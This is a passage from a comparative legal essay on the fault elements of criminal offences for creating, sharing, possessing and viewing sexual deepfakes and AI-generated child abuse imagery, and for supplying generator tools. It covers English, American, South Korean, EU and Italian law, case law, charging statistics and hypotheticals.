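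Those alternatives oddly make Ben's guilt depend on his colleague's reaction. When he posts the picture publicly as a joke, he is guilty if she is deeply upset, even though he never wanted to upset her, but not if she shrugs it off. The wording requires no state of mind about the harm that results, and does not expressly require one about the absence of consent. A court could read in a knowledge requirement, but the reasoning in *Morissette* supports that less strongly for a new offence such as this one.

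In the European Union, Directive 2024/1385 sets a minimum that member states must meet by June 2027. For fakes, Article 5 requires them to punish anyone who intentionally produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum penalty must be at least one year in prison. Member states do not have to punish creation alone. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* criticises the article for leaving out fakes that show a person naked but not engaged in a sexual act. Ben's picture could fall outside the minimum both because it is a simple nude and because it was sent to a closed office chat.

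Article 612-quater of Italy's penal code dates from October 2025 and is not limited to sexual deepfakes. It punishes anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by sharing or publishing, without that person's consent, images, video or voices falsified with AI that could deceive people about whether they are genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove more than under the American Act. They must show that the harm happened and, because serious offences in Italy require intent unless the law provides otherwise, that the accused intended the harm or at least accepted it as a possible result.

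| Law | Conduct | Fault as to consent | Ulterior purpose | Harm required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2015 (now repealed) | Disclosing a private sexual photograph or film | None stated | Intent to cause distress | No | 2 years |
| England, section 66B, basic offence | Sharing, real or fake | No reasonable belief in consent | None | No | 6 months |
| England, section 66B, graver offences | Sharing, real or fake | None stated if the aim is to hurt; otherwise no reasonable belief | Alarm, distress or humiliation; or sexual gratification | No | 2 years |
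| England, 2024 clause (never law) | Creating a fake | As in the row above | As in the row above | No | Fine |
| England, sections 66E and 66F | Creating or requesting a fake | No reasonable belief in consent | None | No | 6 months |
| South Korea, 2020 to 2024 | Making a fake | Intent | Distribution | No | 5 years |
| South Korea since October 2024 | Making a fake | Intent | None | No | 7 years |
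| Australia, federal, 2024 | Transmitting, real or fake | Knowledge or recklessness | None | No | 6 years; 7 if the sender made it |
| New South Wales, 2025 | Producing or distributing | Knowledge or recklessness | None | No | 3 years |
| United States, 2025 | Publishing a fake online | None stated | Intent to harm, unless harm results | Yes, unless intended | 2 years |
| EU directive, article 5 | Producing a fake and making it public | Intent | None | Serious harm must be likely | At least 1 year |
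| Italy, 2025 | Passing on or publishing a deceptive AI fake | Intent | None | Yes | 5 years |

McGlynn's briefing also covers the Netherlands, Denmark and Texas. Article 139h of the Dutch criminal code punishes the intentional and unlawful making of a sexual image with up to a year in prison. A court first applied it to a deepfake in November 2023, sentencing the man who had made and distributed the video to 180 hours of community service. Denmark's government announced plans in October 2024 to criminalise production "regardless of purpose". Texas legislators, by contrast, wrote an intent to deceive into their definition of a deepfake video in 2023. McGlynn points out that a defendant could say the video was meant as humour or art, and that the offence does not expressly cover still images.

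### Does a bad motive make the wrong?

McGlynn's main argument is that the wrong lies in making someone into sexual material without their consent, whatever the maker intended. She compares it to voyeurism, which most countries punish even if the voyeur shows the pictures to nobody. She argues that a fake lets a man do the same thing more easily, since he does not have to be near the woman.

The comparison is persuasive only if a fake wrongs a woman who never hears of it. McGlynn gives two reasons why it does, besides the violation itself. First, someone could leak or hack the file, so its existence puts her at risk in a way that a fantasy or a memory does not. Second, women in general withdraw from public and online life because anyone could do this to them. The argument from risk is strong when people keep the pictures but weaker when someone deletes one a minute after making it, so the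 case against that person depends more on the effect on women generally.

McGlynn also argues that a motive requirement makes police less likely to pursue a report, because they know they need extra evidence. The case then never reaches a prosecutor, who might have found the motive easy to prove. Supporters of the 2024 clause answered that official guidance could show police how to gather that evidence. McGlynn replied that this would be solving a problem legislators did not need to create.

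The argument for requiring a motive is that it would separate abuse from foolishness. A sixteen-year-old who makes a fake nude of a teacher on a dare commits the same offence under section 66E as a stalker who has made hundreds of his neighbour. A conviction for a sexual offence carries more stigma than most, so there is good reason for the law to distinguish between the two. McGlynn replies that police and prosecutors already have guidance limiting the use of criminal law against young people. She quotes the Law Commission, which relied on the same discretion when it rejected a similar objection to its sharing offence.

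She relies on guidance to protect the foolish after rejecting it as a cure for the motive test. These positions are in some tension but compatible, because deciding not to charge a teenager requires no proof, whereas establishing a motive does. However, this leaves a prosecutor to decide whether conduct was abuse or folly, and the accused can no longer ask a jury to decide.

Another objection to a consent test is that it could lead to questions at trial about the victim's sexual history. Lord Parkinson, a government minister, preferred a motive test for this reason during debates on cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited sexual images. McGlynn replies that the remedy is to improve how police and courts treat victims, and that the government had accepted a consent test for sharing anyway. The objection is also weaker for fakes than for real photographs. Former partners may dispute what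 one of them agreed to when a photograph was taken, but a woman whose face a stranger put on another body has usually had no dealings with him about it.

*The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further than McGlynn by proposing strict liability based on lack of consent. That would change the outcome mainly for people who reasonably believed they had permission. If a prankster used the colleague's phone to ask Ben for a silly nude picture of her, Ben would be guilty under strict liability but innocent under section 66E. Convicting him would do little for victims, since the English rule does not protect a maker who has no such message.

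Using motive only to grade the offence avoids much of this dispute, as the English sharing law shows. Prosecutors who cannot prove the motive can still get a conviction, and a court can distinguish offenders who meant to humiliate. McGlynn and Rackley opposed even this in their response to the Law Commission's proposals, because they saw no need for a hierarchy of offences or victims. Their objection has some force if the police treat the basic offence as trivial. Otherwise grading seems the better choice, because it adds little to prosecutors' work and tells the public more about what a convicted person did. Parliament's reason for adopting it for sharing but not for creation is less clear.

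### Did more people face charges?

English data allow a rough test of the claim that the need to prove motive stopped prosecutions, but they cover all intimate images, not just deepfakes. When an MP asked how many recorded cases involved deepfakes, a Home Office minister replied that the information "is not centrally held", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

Prosecutors started 206 cases in 2015–16, the first year of the offence that required intent to cause distress. *"Revenge Porn" and Section 33* (2017) compares this with figures suggesting that only 39% of reports led to any action. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, obtained data from 24 police forces, which recorded 13,860 offences between January 2019 and July 2022. The forces brought charges in 4% of these cases and dropped 22% because of what the police call evidential difficulties.

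*Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by Fflur Jones of Refuge, compares outcomes at 25 police forces before and after the change of January 2024. In the year to June 2022, when prosecutors still had to prove the intent, these forces recorded 4,058 offences and charged 236 people. In the year to June 2025, when lack of consent was enough, they recorded 5,151 offences and charged 233 people. The charging rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

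If police had been failing to prove purpose in half of their otherwise sound cases, removing that requirement should have roughly doubled the number of charges. The number stayed the same, which is fairly good evidence that something else was limiting charges. The requirement may still have had some effect, since other things changed too.

Another obstacle is that many victims withdraw or cannot support a case. Between July 2021 and February 2026 the 25 forces recorded 21,905 offences. In 31% of them the police had identified a suspect but the victim withdrew or could not support the case. In another 25% they had a suspect and a willing victim but dropped the case for lack of evidence. The figures do not show which element was missing. But Refuge's caseworkers told Jones that victims often do not have the images, and that police are slow to take the suspect's devices, which gives him time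 to delete files. These problems are as serious under a consent test as under an intent test.

Differences between police forces support the same conclusion. Cheshire brought charges in 10.4% of its cases over the whole period and Staffordshire in 2.9%, although both applied the same statutes.

The new law may also have changed which cases the police record. Recorded offences at the 25 forces rose by 26% between the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2025. Across England and Wales, police recorded about 13,000 more sexual offences in the year to March 2025 because of the new sharing and cyberflashing offences, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025). If many of the additional reports concerned less serious incidents, we would expect the charging rate to fall, but that would not explain why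 the number of charges stayed flat.

A time limit could explain part of that. Only magistrates' courts can try the basic sharing offence, and prosecutors normally have six months from the date of such an offence to start a case. If a victim discovers the picture seven months after it was shared, prosecutors can bring only the more serious versions of the offence, which require proof of a purpose. For the creation offence, Parliament gave prosecutors up to three years, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this longer limit to basic sharing, but that part of the Act was not yet in force in July 2026.

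Conviction figures are less complete. In West Yorkshire, the Crown Prosecution Service's *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024* lists 9 convictions in 2021, 11 in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 12 in the first half of 2024. The higher rate in 2024 may not be a real increase, because the service had destroyed the files of 27 other cases and some of the 2024 convictions may have been for offences under the old law. Courts imposed custodial sentences in 36 of the 47 cases. Cases that end in conviction are evidently serious ones, in which the motive may have been easy to prove anyway.

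The creation offence is too recent to appear in any of these figures. South Korea's figures are larger but hard to interpret. Its police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, but most of the public alarm and the accompanying wave of reports began in August 2024, two months before the law stopped requiring a purpose of distribution.

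## When is it a crime just to possess or view the output?

The October 2024 amendment that removed the requirement of a purpose to distribute from South Korean law also made it an offence to possess, buy, store or view a sexual deepfake, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. The English offences of creating, requesting and sharing a fake of an adult do not cover possessing one. Carla and David, who have the colleague's picture on their phones but did not make it, are therefore safe in England if she is an adult. If she is seventeen, they may not be, because the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess an indecent image of a child.

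Possession offences are relatively easy to prove because the file is most of the evidence, and prosecutors don't have to show who made the picture or why. But a phone can hold thousands of files its owner has never looked at, so courts have had to decide what counts as possessing a file and how much the owner must know about it.

### What counts as having a file

English law on possession starts from drug cases. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks* (1974), Lord Diplock said that a person possesses whatever they know to be in their custody or under their physical control.

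*Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000) applied that idea to computers. A browser had stored indecent images of children in a hidden cache, a folder of copies that the program saves automatically. The court quashed the user's conviction for possessing the cached images because he did not know that the cache existed. The judges compared him to someone with a gun in his hold-all. He must know that he has the bag to possess it or the gun, but he need not know that the gun is inside.

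Deleted files raise the opposite problem, because the user knew about them and tried to get rid of them. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it. The court applied this two years later in the case of Christopher Rowe. Police had taken 20 floppy disks and a computer from his bedroom, and most of the images on them were deleted files that he could have recovered only with specialist software, according to the Law Gazette's *Computers*. He had last opened the few surviving files years before the date on the charge. The court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider the deletions when deciding what he knew, according to LCCSA's *R v Christopher Rowe* (2008).

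Under *Porter*, whether someone possesses a deleted file depends on that person's skill with computers. A commentary in Police Professional's *Indecent images deleted from computers, closure of premises* calls this unsatisfactory because an expert could give up possession only by throwing the laptop away.

The bag in *Atkins* could correspond to the whole device or to a single file. The Court of Appeal addressed this in 2018 in *R v Okaro (No 3)*, where the accused said he had neither asked for nor viewed files he received over WhatsApp. The judges thought it unrealistic to require knowledge of the contents of every file on a phone. They held that someone possesses a file if he is aware of it, or of a package of files that includes it, and can open it (*Court of Appeal clarifies Meaning of 'Possession' in Indecent Images Prosecutions*).

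So if David does not know that his phone saved anything from the chat, he does not possess what it saved. If he knows that the chat contains forty pictures, he may possess all forty even if he has never looked at them. In *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children*, Gillespie applies the same reasoning to cloud storage. He argues that someone who deletes a picture from a phone that has already uploaded a copy still possesses the copy if he knew that the phone uploads pictures automatically.

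### Who proves what in England

Two English statutes cover AI-generated indecent images of children that look like photographs. The Protection of Children Act 1978 punishes making them with up to ten years in prison, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 punishes possessing them with up to five. Both apply to any "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made.

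For possession, prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused knew what the file showed. He has a defence if he proves, on the balance of probabilities, that he had not seen the picture and neither knew nor had any cause to suspect that it was an indecent image of a child. It is also a defence to prove that he had a legitimate reason for having it, or that someone sent it without any request by him or on his behalf and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Court of Appeal in *Okaro* reasoned that these defences would be pointless if the prosecution had to prove knowledge. Parliament had in effect chosen one of the compromises that Lord Reid suggested in *Sweet v Parsley*, moving the burden of proof to the accused without abolishing fault.

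Carla opened the message, so she cannot say that she had not seen the picture. She would have to argue that she did not ask for it and deleted it quickly.

Robyn Williams, a senior officer in London's Metropolitan Police, was in much the same position. Her sister had sent her a video of a child being abused over WhatsApp, apparently to show how disgusting it was. Williams accepted that it was on her phone but denied having seen it, and forensic evidence could not show whether she had played it. The prosecution showed the jury the explicit still preview that would have appeared in the chat. Williams had kept the message open for at least 12 seconds, phoned her sister within a minute, and written "please call" underneath. The jury convicted her in November 2019, and the Court of Appeal later refused her permission to appeal. Gillespie points out that juries in such cases rarely have to guess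 what someone was thinking, because there is other evidence. There may be much less such evidence for an AI image in an unopened folder.

Making is a more serious offence with a stricter fault element. The accused must act deliberately, knowing that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. But English judges define making broadly enough to include downloading a picture or opening it on a screen, because each creates a new copy. English law therefore punishes viewing without having a separate offence of viewing. Gillespie notes the odd result that someone like Carla does not make an image when she first opens an unsolicited picture, because she does not know what it is, but does if she opens it again.

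Neither offence allows for a mistake about age. In *R v Land*, in the late 1990s, the Court of Appeal refused to recognise a defence of honest mistake, so liability on that point is strict for anyone who has looked at the picture. Gillespie thinks this is unjust and would allow a defence of reasonable belief that the person was an adult. The rule works strangely with generated people, who, unlike photographed models, have no actual age that a viewer could check. The test under the 1978 Act is the impression the image conveys, so a man who asks an image generator for a nude nineteen-year-old, looks at the result and keeps it is guilty of possession if the jurors think she looks seventeen.

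Images that do not look like photographs come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Section 62 punishes possession of a "prohibited image of a child" with up to three years in prison. The image must be pornographic, it must be grossly offensive or obscene, and it must either focus on a child's genitals or show one of the sexual acts listed in the section. The child can be imaginary. The accused has the same three defences and again has to prove them. If a user adds "in the style of a cartoon" to a prompt, the output may move from the 1988 Act to the 2009 Act, which would lower the maximum sentence by two years.

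### American federal law

American prosecutors have to prove more. Under 18 U.S.C. 2252A, a person must "knowingly" possess child pornography or knowingly access it "with intent to view". In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), which interpreted a neighbouring section, the Supreme Court took close to the opposite position from *Land*, holding that the accused must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that the performer is a minor.

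Federal courts have treated hidden copies much as English courts do. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western states, held that a man who did not know about his browser's cache did not possess the thousands of images in it. In *United States v. Flyer* (2011), it overturned a conviction based on deleted files because there was no evidence that the accused could recover them. Since 2008, federal law has also covered accessing such images with intent to view them, so a prosecutor can charge someone for looking even if they never knew that the computer kept a copy. The intent requirement protects a person who reaches such an image by accident.

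The section covers a computer-generated image if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor. The accused has a defence if he proves that nobody used an actual minor to produce it, but not if the image shows an identifiable child. Someone who uses a LoRA file trained on photographs of one girl therefore cannot rely on this defence if people can recognise her in the result. It is less clear whether the defence is available when a general model was trained on photographs of many real children, which legislators had little reason to consider when they wrote the defence in 2003.

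18 U.S.C. 1466A covers drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, and the child depicted need not exist. The image must be obscene or, for certain extreme acts, lack serious artistic or other value. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew what the image depicted, but not that he knew it was legally obscene. Anderegg, the Wisconsin man with the Stable Diffusion prompts, faces charges under this section. Whether the Constitution protects keeping obscene images at home is a separate question.

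Both sections also give the accused a defence if he proves that he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The maximum prison sentence for a first possession offence is ten years, or twenty if a child shown is under twelve or prepubescent.

More than 20 U.S. states treat possession of AI-made abuse images of children as a felony, and a few punish viewing, according to *Deepfake sex crimes in Gyeonggi Province*, a Korean public research report (백 and 박, 2025). Legislators can also make possession a crime only when the holder has a particular purpose. In 2025, a Kansas House committee recommended punishing possession of an artificially generated depiction "with intent to arouse or satisfy the sexual desires" of the holder or someone else (Kansas Legislature's *Reports of Standing Committees* (2025)). Such wording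 would protect a content moderator or a person who kept an image as evidence.

### South Korea and the word "knowingly"

The Korean possession offence is in article 14-2, paragraph 4, of the sexual crimes statute. On 25 September 2024 the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved a version that applied only to people who "knowingly" possessed or viewed sexual deepfakes. Members worried that the police might investigate people who had stored a deepfake without realising what it was (The Asia Business Daily, *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*, 2024). Others objected that the word did not fit the existing legal system and its terminology.

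The next day the opposition proposed an amendment deleting the word. The Assembly accepted it and passed the bill by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions, according to the same newspaper's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*.

Many English-language accounts miss that last step. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* correctly describes the committee's text but predates the final vote. Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), a Korea Herald story published on the evening of the vote, still says the new law protects people who act unknowingly. The enacted paragraph does not contain the word "knowingly". South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) set out the paragraph's terms in a judgment of 30 April 2026, and they cover anyone who "possesses, purchases,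 stores or views" such material.

The prosecution must still prove intent even though the Assembly deleted "knowingly" from the deepfake offence. The Criminal Act's general rule on ignorance of the facts applies unless a statute provides otherwise, and article 8 extends that rule to offences in other statutes. Deleting the word did not create an exception, so the Asia Business Daily's conclusion that people could now be punished even if they did not know that a video was a deepfake does not follow. The neighbouring offence of possessing covertly filmed images does not contain "knowingly" either. If the Assembly had kept the word in one paragraph, defendants and prosecutors would have argued about why it was missing from the other.

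The deletion of "knowingly" may still matter in some cases. Korean intent includes dolus eventualis, so a person who thinks a video may be a deepfake made against someone's will, and watches it anyway, can be guilty. "Knowingly" might have required something closer to certainty. A prosecutor could also argue that the Assembly must have meant something by the deletion, since it did write "knowingly" into the offence of possessing child abuse material.

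The April 2026 ruling makes that argument harder. The Supreme Court said that the crime begins when a person starts to possess a file "knowing" that it is such a fake, and lasts until he gives up control of it. The court did not need this point to decide the case, because the prosecution alleged that the defendant had made the fakes himself. The judges took the formula from earlier rulings, at least one of which concerned child abuse material, where the statute itself requires knowledge. Still, the remark is the best evidence so far of how the court reads the paragraph.

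The Supreme Court decided whether the new offence applied to files saved before the law took effect on 16 October 2024. The defendant had saved 195 fakes in 2019 and 2020, including one with a fellow student's face, and still had them when investigators seized them in December 2024. An appeal court acquitted him because he had done nothing new with them since the law took effect. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal for the two months between 16 October and the seizure, and sent the case back. Under its ruling, anyone who knowingly kept such a file after the law took effect committed the offence, even if they did nothing else with it.

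In another Korean case, a court sentenced a doctoral student in September 2026 for making sexual fakes of seven women from his laboratory, according to *Chinese doctoral student in South Korea gets 18 months for 1,141 AI-faked sexual images* (Hao 郝, 2026). His lawyer told the appeal court in November that the computer's temporary-file function had stored the images automatically. This resembles the defence to possession in *Atkins*, but it is no answer to a charge of making. The lawyer used it to argue that the student had not meant to distribute the images, which since 2024 can affect only the sentence. The appeal court is due to rule on 15 December.

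The paragraph has gaps unrelated to knowledge. Baek and Park point out that the offence concerns edited or synthesised versions of existing material, so it may not cover an image of a real person that a model generates without an original. They also note that it is not a crime to keep a real sex video, filmed with a partner's consent, after she has asked for it to be deleted.

The offence also does not cover images of invented people. A district court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nudes on Telegram because the evidence did not establish that the women existed (Jung, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*). Ten members of the Assembly have proposed up to three years in prison for possessing or viewing such images if viewers could mistake the person for a real one. Courts would then not need to decide whether the holder knew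 that the person shown had not consented, since there would be no real person to consent.

### Bomb manuals and biological agents

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing the information online. The government first proposed to punish only people who viewed it three or more times, but Parliament made a single viewing enough.

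The House of Lords held in *R v G* (2009) that prosecutors must prove the accused knew he had the record and knew what kind of information was in it. They do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. G was a mentally ill prisoner who had collected material about explosives to annoy the prison staff. The Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse, which is the statute's main defence. Like Ben, he was guilty even though he had no wish to hurt anyone. For excuses that do count, such as journalism or academic research, the accused has only an evidential burden.

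In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Congress added subsection (b) in 2001 for cases in which prosecutors could not prove that purpose. It sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly possesses an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that is not reasonably justified by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. The lack of justification is part of the offence, so the prosecution has to prove it.

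This approach works better for biological agents and toxins than for images. The amount of ricin in someone's kitchen is evidence of why they have it, and few people acquire ricin by accident. An abuse image on a phone is much weaker evidence of how it got there.

| Law | Conduct | What the prosecution must prove about knowledge | What excuses the accused, and who proves it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
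| England, 1978 Act | Making a realistic child image, including by opening it | That it was, or was likely to be, such an image | Ignorance is not a separate defence | 10 years |
| England, 1988 Act | Possessing one | Awareness of the file | Unseen and unsuspected, unsolicited, or legitimate reason; the accused | 5 years |
| England, 2009 Act | Possessing a non-photographic one | Probably the same | The same; the accused | 3 years |
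| US, section 2252A | Possessing, or accessing to view | Knowledge of the file and its nature | Fewer than three and promptly dealt with, or no real child used; the accused | 10 or 20 years |
| US, section 1466A | Possessing an obscene depiction | Knowledge of the file and its nature | Fewer than three and promptly dealt with; the accused | 10 or 20 years |
| South Korea, article 14-2(4) | Possessing, buying, storing or viewing a sexual deepfake | Intent, including dolus eventualis | No special defence | 3 years |
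| UK, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing information useful to a terrorist | Awareness of the record and the kind of information | Reasonable excuse; the prosecution must disprove it once raised | 15 years |
| US, section 175(b) | Possessing a biological agent without peaceful justification | Knowing possession | Peaceful justification; the prosecution must prove there is none | 10 years |

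### The folder the user never opens

AI agents make unknowing possession more likely because they can save files that nobody has looked at. Suppose Femi, who designs posters, asks an agent to collect two hundred pictures of swimmers and to generate more if it finds too few. The agent saves them all in one folder, including a realistic sexual image of a child. Femi never opens the folder.

In England, a user probably possesses an illegal image if he knows that his AI agent has saved the package of files containing it and he can open that package. This is enough under *Okaro*, even if he doesn't know the image is there. To defend himself, he would have to prove that he had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was. An ordinary request and a record showing that nobody opened the file should be enough, provided the record survives. He loses the defence if he read a message from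 the agent saying that some of the results might be illegal.

The defence for unsolicited images may not help him either. It applies only if no request for the picture was made "by him or on his behalf", and he sent the agent to fetch pictures. He could argue that he never asked for pictures of this kind.

If the agent instead kept the image in a working directory that Femi had never heard of, he does not possess it, like the user in *Atkins*. If it downloaded the image and then deleted it, he does not possess it under *Porter* as long as he cannot get it back. But an agent that can find and run recovery software may let an ordinary user recover files that otherwise only an expert could. A court that took *Porter* literally might then say that Femi still controls files he could not recover by himself. A better reading would require him to know that the deleted image exists and that the agent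 could restore it.

Femi has not made the image under the 1978 Act, because he did not know that such a picture was likely. That would change if the agent had returned abuse images from one website and he had then sent it back there for more. In *R v Harrison* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man whose images may have come from automatic pop-ups, because he knew that the sites he visited produced pop-ups and that some were likely to show children.

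Femi's folder might also be on a drive he shares with clients. Possessing indecent images of children "with a view to" distributing them is a more serious offence in England, but *R v Dooley* (2005) would protect him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had left six such files in a folder open to other users of a file-sharing network. The judges said that letting others have the files had to be at least one of his reasons for leaving them there, and that foreseeing others might take them was not enough.

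In the United States, Femi is not guilty while the folder stays closed, because he does not know about the image. The prosecution would have to prove that he knew, or that he strongly suspected and deliberately avoided looking. Once he opens the folder, the statutory defence for people who promptly delete or report what they find applies only to fewer than three images, and an agent that collects one by mistake may well collect ten. If he deletes the files as soon as he sees them, he could still argue that he never knowingly kept them, but without the statutory defence he would need a jury to accept that argument.

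In South Korea the child image would fall under the statute that requires knowledge. Daeryun Law, a Korean law firm, mentions cases in which people avoided punishment because they had downloaded such material unknowingly and deleted it as soon as they saw what it was. If the image were a sexual deepfake of an adult, possessing it would not be an offence in England, but in South Korea article 14-2 would apply. Femi would then be guilty only if he had thought the folder might contain a fake made against someone's will and accepted that possibility. Asking for pictures of swimmers does not suggest that he had, but asking for nude pictures of celebrities from anywhere on the internet might. If he later opens the folder, recognises the fake and leaves it there, he is guilty from then on, and under the April 2026 ruling he can be guilty without doing anything more with it.

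## When is it a crime to make or possess the generator?

A LoRA file trained on one girl's photographs contains no pictures, only numbers that steer an image model towards her face. The offences of making and possessing indecent images therefore do not cover the file until someone uses it to generate such an image. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on one child's likeness, and sell the results to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation finds LoRA files on dark web forums, and one web page it found had links to models of 128 named victims.

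Legislators close that gap with tool offences, which punish making, having or supplying a tool that can produce illegal output. Fault is harder to settle for these offences than for those covering the output, because the accused may never have seen an illegal picture and the tool may have lawful uses. Two offences in the 2026 Act concern image generators, and they differ in how they treat the accused's purpose.

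### Abuse-image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child abuse images, or for facilitating their creation, whether the images are realistic or non-photographic "prohibited images". It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the section covers a LoRA file, a website that runs one and arguably a list of prompts written for the purpose. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as for possessing a realistic image.

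Neither limb contains a word such as "intentionally" or "knowingly". In the first limb, the fault element probably comes from the words "for use". A grandmother who trains a LoRA on thirty holiday photographs of her grandson so that she can put him on birthday cards has not made the file for creating abuse images, although an offender could use it for that.

In the second limb, the same words describe the file's history, and the holder's plans do not matter. If an offender had trained an identical file in order to make abuse images, everyone with a copy would be guilty unless they could prove a defence.

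There are two main defences, and neither is available to makers. People accused of possession have a defence if they prove that nobody requested the file on their behalf and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People accused of possessing or supplying it have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was.

That omission is harmless if "for use" refers to the maker's own aim, because nobody can make a thing with the aim of creating abuse images without knowing it. But if a court judged the file by how it looks to others, an unwitting maker would be guilty. The presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* favours the first reading. So does the Act's offence on nudification tools, because there Parliament expressly told courts to ask what a reasonable person would think. The drafting history also gives slight support. A government amendment, recorded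 in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), introduced the two limbs and put "for use" directly after "make or adapt a thing". Ministers described the change as technical.

The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse imagery. The section does not mention optimising and does not exempt developers, so whether that assurance holds also depends on what "for use" means. A hosting company is explicitly exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.

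On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence in section 72 as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force. The Act had become law on 29 April, and the government had brought some of it into force on 29 June.

Parliament kept the intent requirement for a related offence, which was also not in force in August. Section 77 makes it an offence to provide, maintain or moderate an internet service "with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse". The maximum sentence is ten years. Running a website is ordinary work, and a host who doesn't know what users are doing commits no offence under that section.

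### Nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 66I, which has been in force since 29 June 2026 and makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. The offence concerns images of adults and does not cover possession. If Anna has a nudification app on her phone, she commits no offence until she uses it on someone who has not consented.

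The ministers responsible explained that the offence targets the people and companies that design and supply such tools, not the people who use them (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026).

Subsection (3) settles the question that section 46A leaves open by requiring the court to ask whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say that the accused made or supplied the thing for this use. Even if a website owner sincerely thinks of the site as entertainment or a tool for artists, jurors can judge its purpose from its name, its advertisements, the sample pictures and the button marked "undress".

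The Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), calls this strict liability. The prosecution has to prove that the accused made or supplied the thing and that a reasonable person would see it as a generator, but doesn't have to prove what the accused knew or wanted. The test is still closer to negligence than to the milk cases, where a seller of adulterated milk was guilty even if no reasonable person could have spotted the problem.

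The accused has a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the thing to make intimate images without consent. The government's reason for reversing the burden of proof is that a supplier knows what precautions it took, and requiring the prosecution to prove their absence would, in the memorandum's words, "significantly limit the ability to prosecute the offence".

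This defence matters most to suppliers with a lawful business. Hanson and Levitt say the offence covers all such generators, even those that make only consensual images. A company that lets adult performers generate nude pictures of themselves would therefore have to rely on its precautions, such as checking that each uploaded face belongs to the account holder. If it overlooked one reasonable precaution, it would lose the defence.

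Under both sections, a company's directors are guilty along with it only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A company can therefore be convicted under section 66I without proof of fault, but a director who merely failed to notice the offence cannot. The Act also makes a company liable for any crime a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, as described in Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. This rule is more useful to prosecutors under section 46A, where they may need to prove that someone had a particular purpose.

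### Why hacking tools still require intent

Computer-crime law has dealt for much longer with tools that have both good and bad uses. More than 70 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime from 2001. Article 6 requires states to punish people who produce, sell, distribute or possess a program designed or adapted "primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer, if they intend someone to use it for one of those offences. States can opt out of much of the article, and it does not cover authorised testing.

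The UK implemented the article through section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. The section punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an item, including a program or data, intending it to be used for a computer offence. It also punishes supplying an item believing it is likely to be used that way, and obtaining one to commit such an offence or to pass it on for that use. Possession alone is not an offence. The maximum sentence is two years.

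The belief test covers people who do not care what the customer does. Suppose Grace sells a password-cracking program to a man who says he wants to read his former wife's email. She only wants his money, but she believes he will probably use it as he says, so she is guilty.

The meaning of "likely" is less clear when a company releases a general AI model that can write attack code. With a million users, the company can be nearly certain that at least one will misuse it, but the chance that any particular user will is tiny. If near certainty about at least one user were enough, the developer of almost any capable coding model would be guilty, and so would developers of standard security software. A court would probably ask instead how likely misuse was by the particular customer or the group the supplier was targeting. Under that test, someone who advertises a model on a criminal forum would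 be guilty, but the general developer would not.

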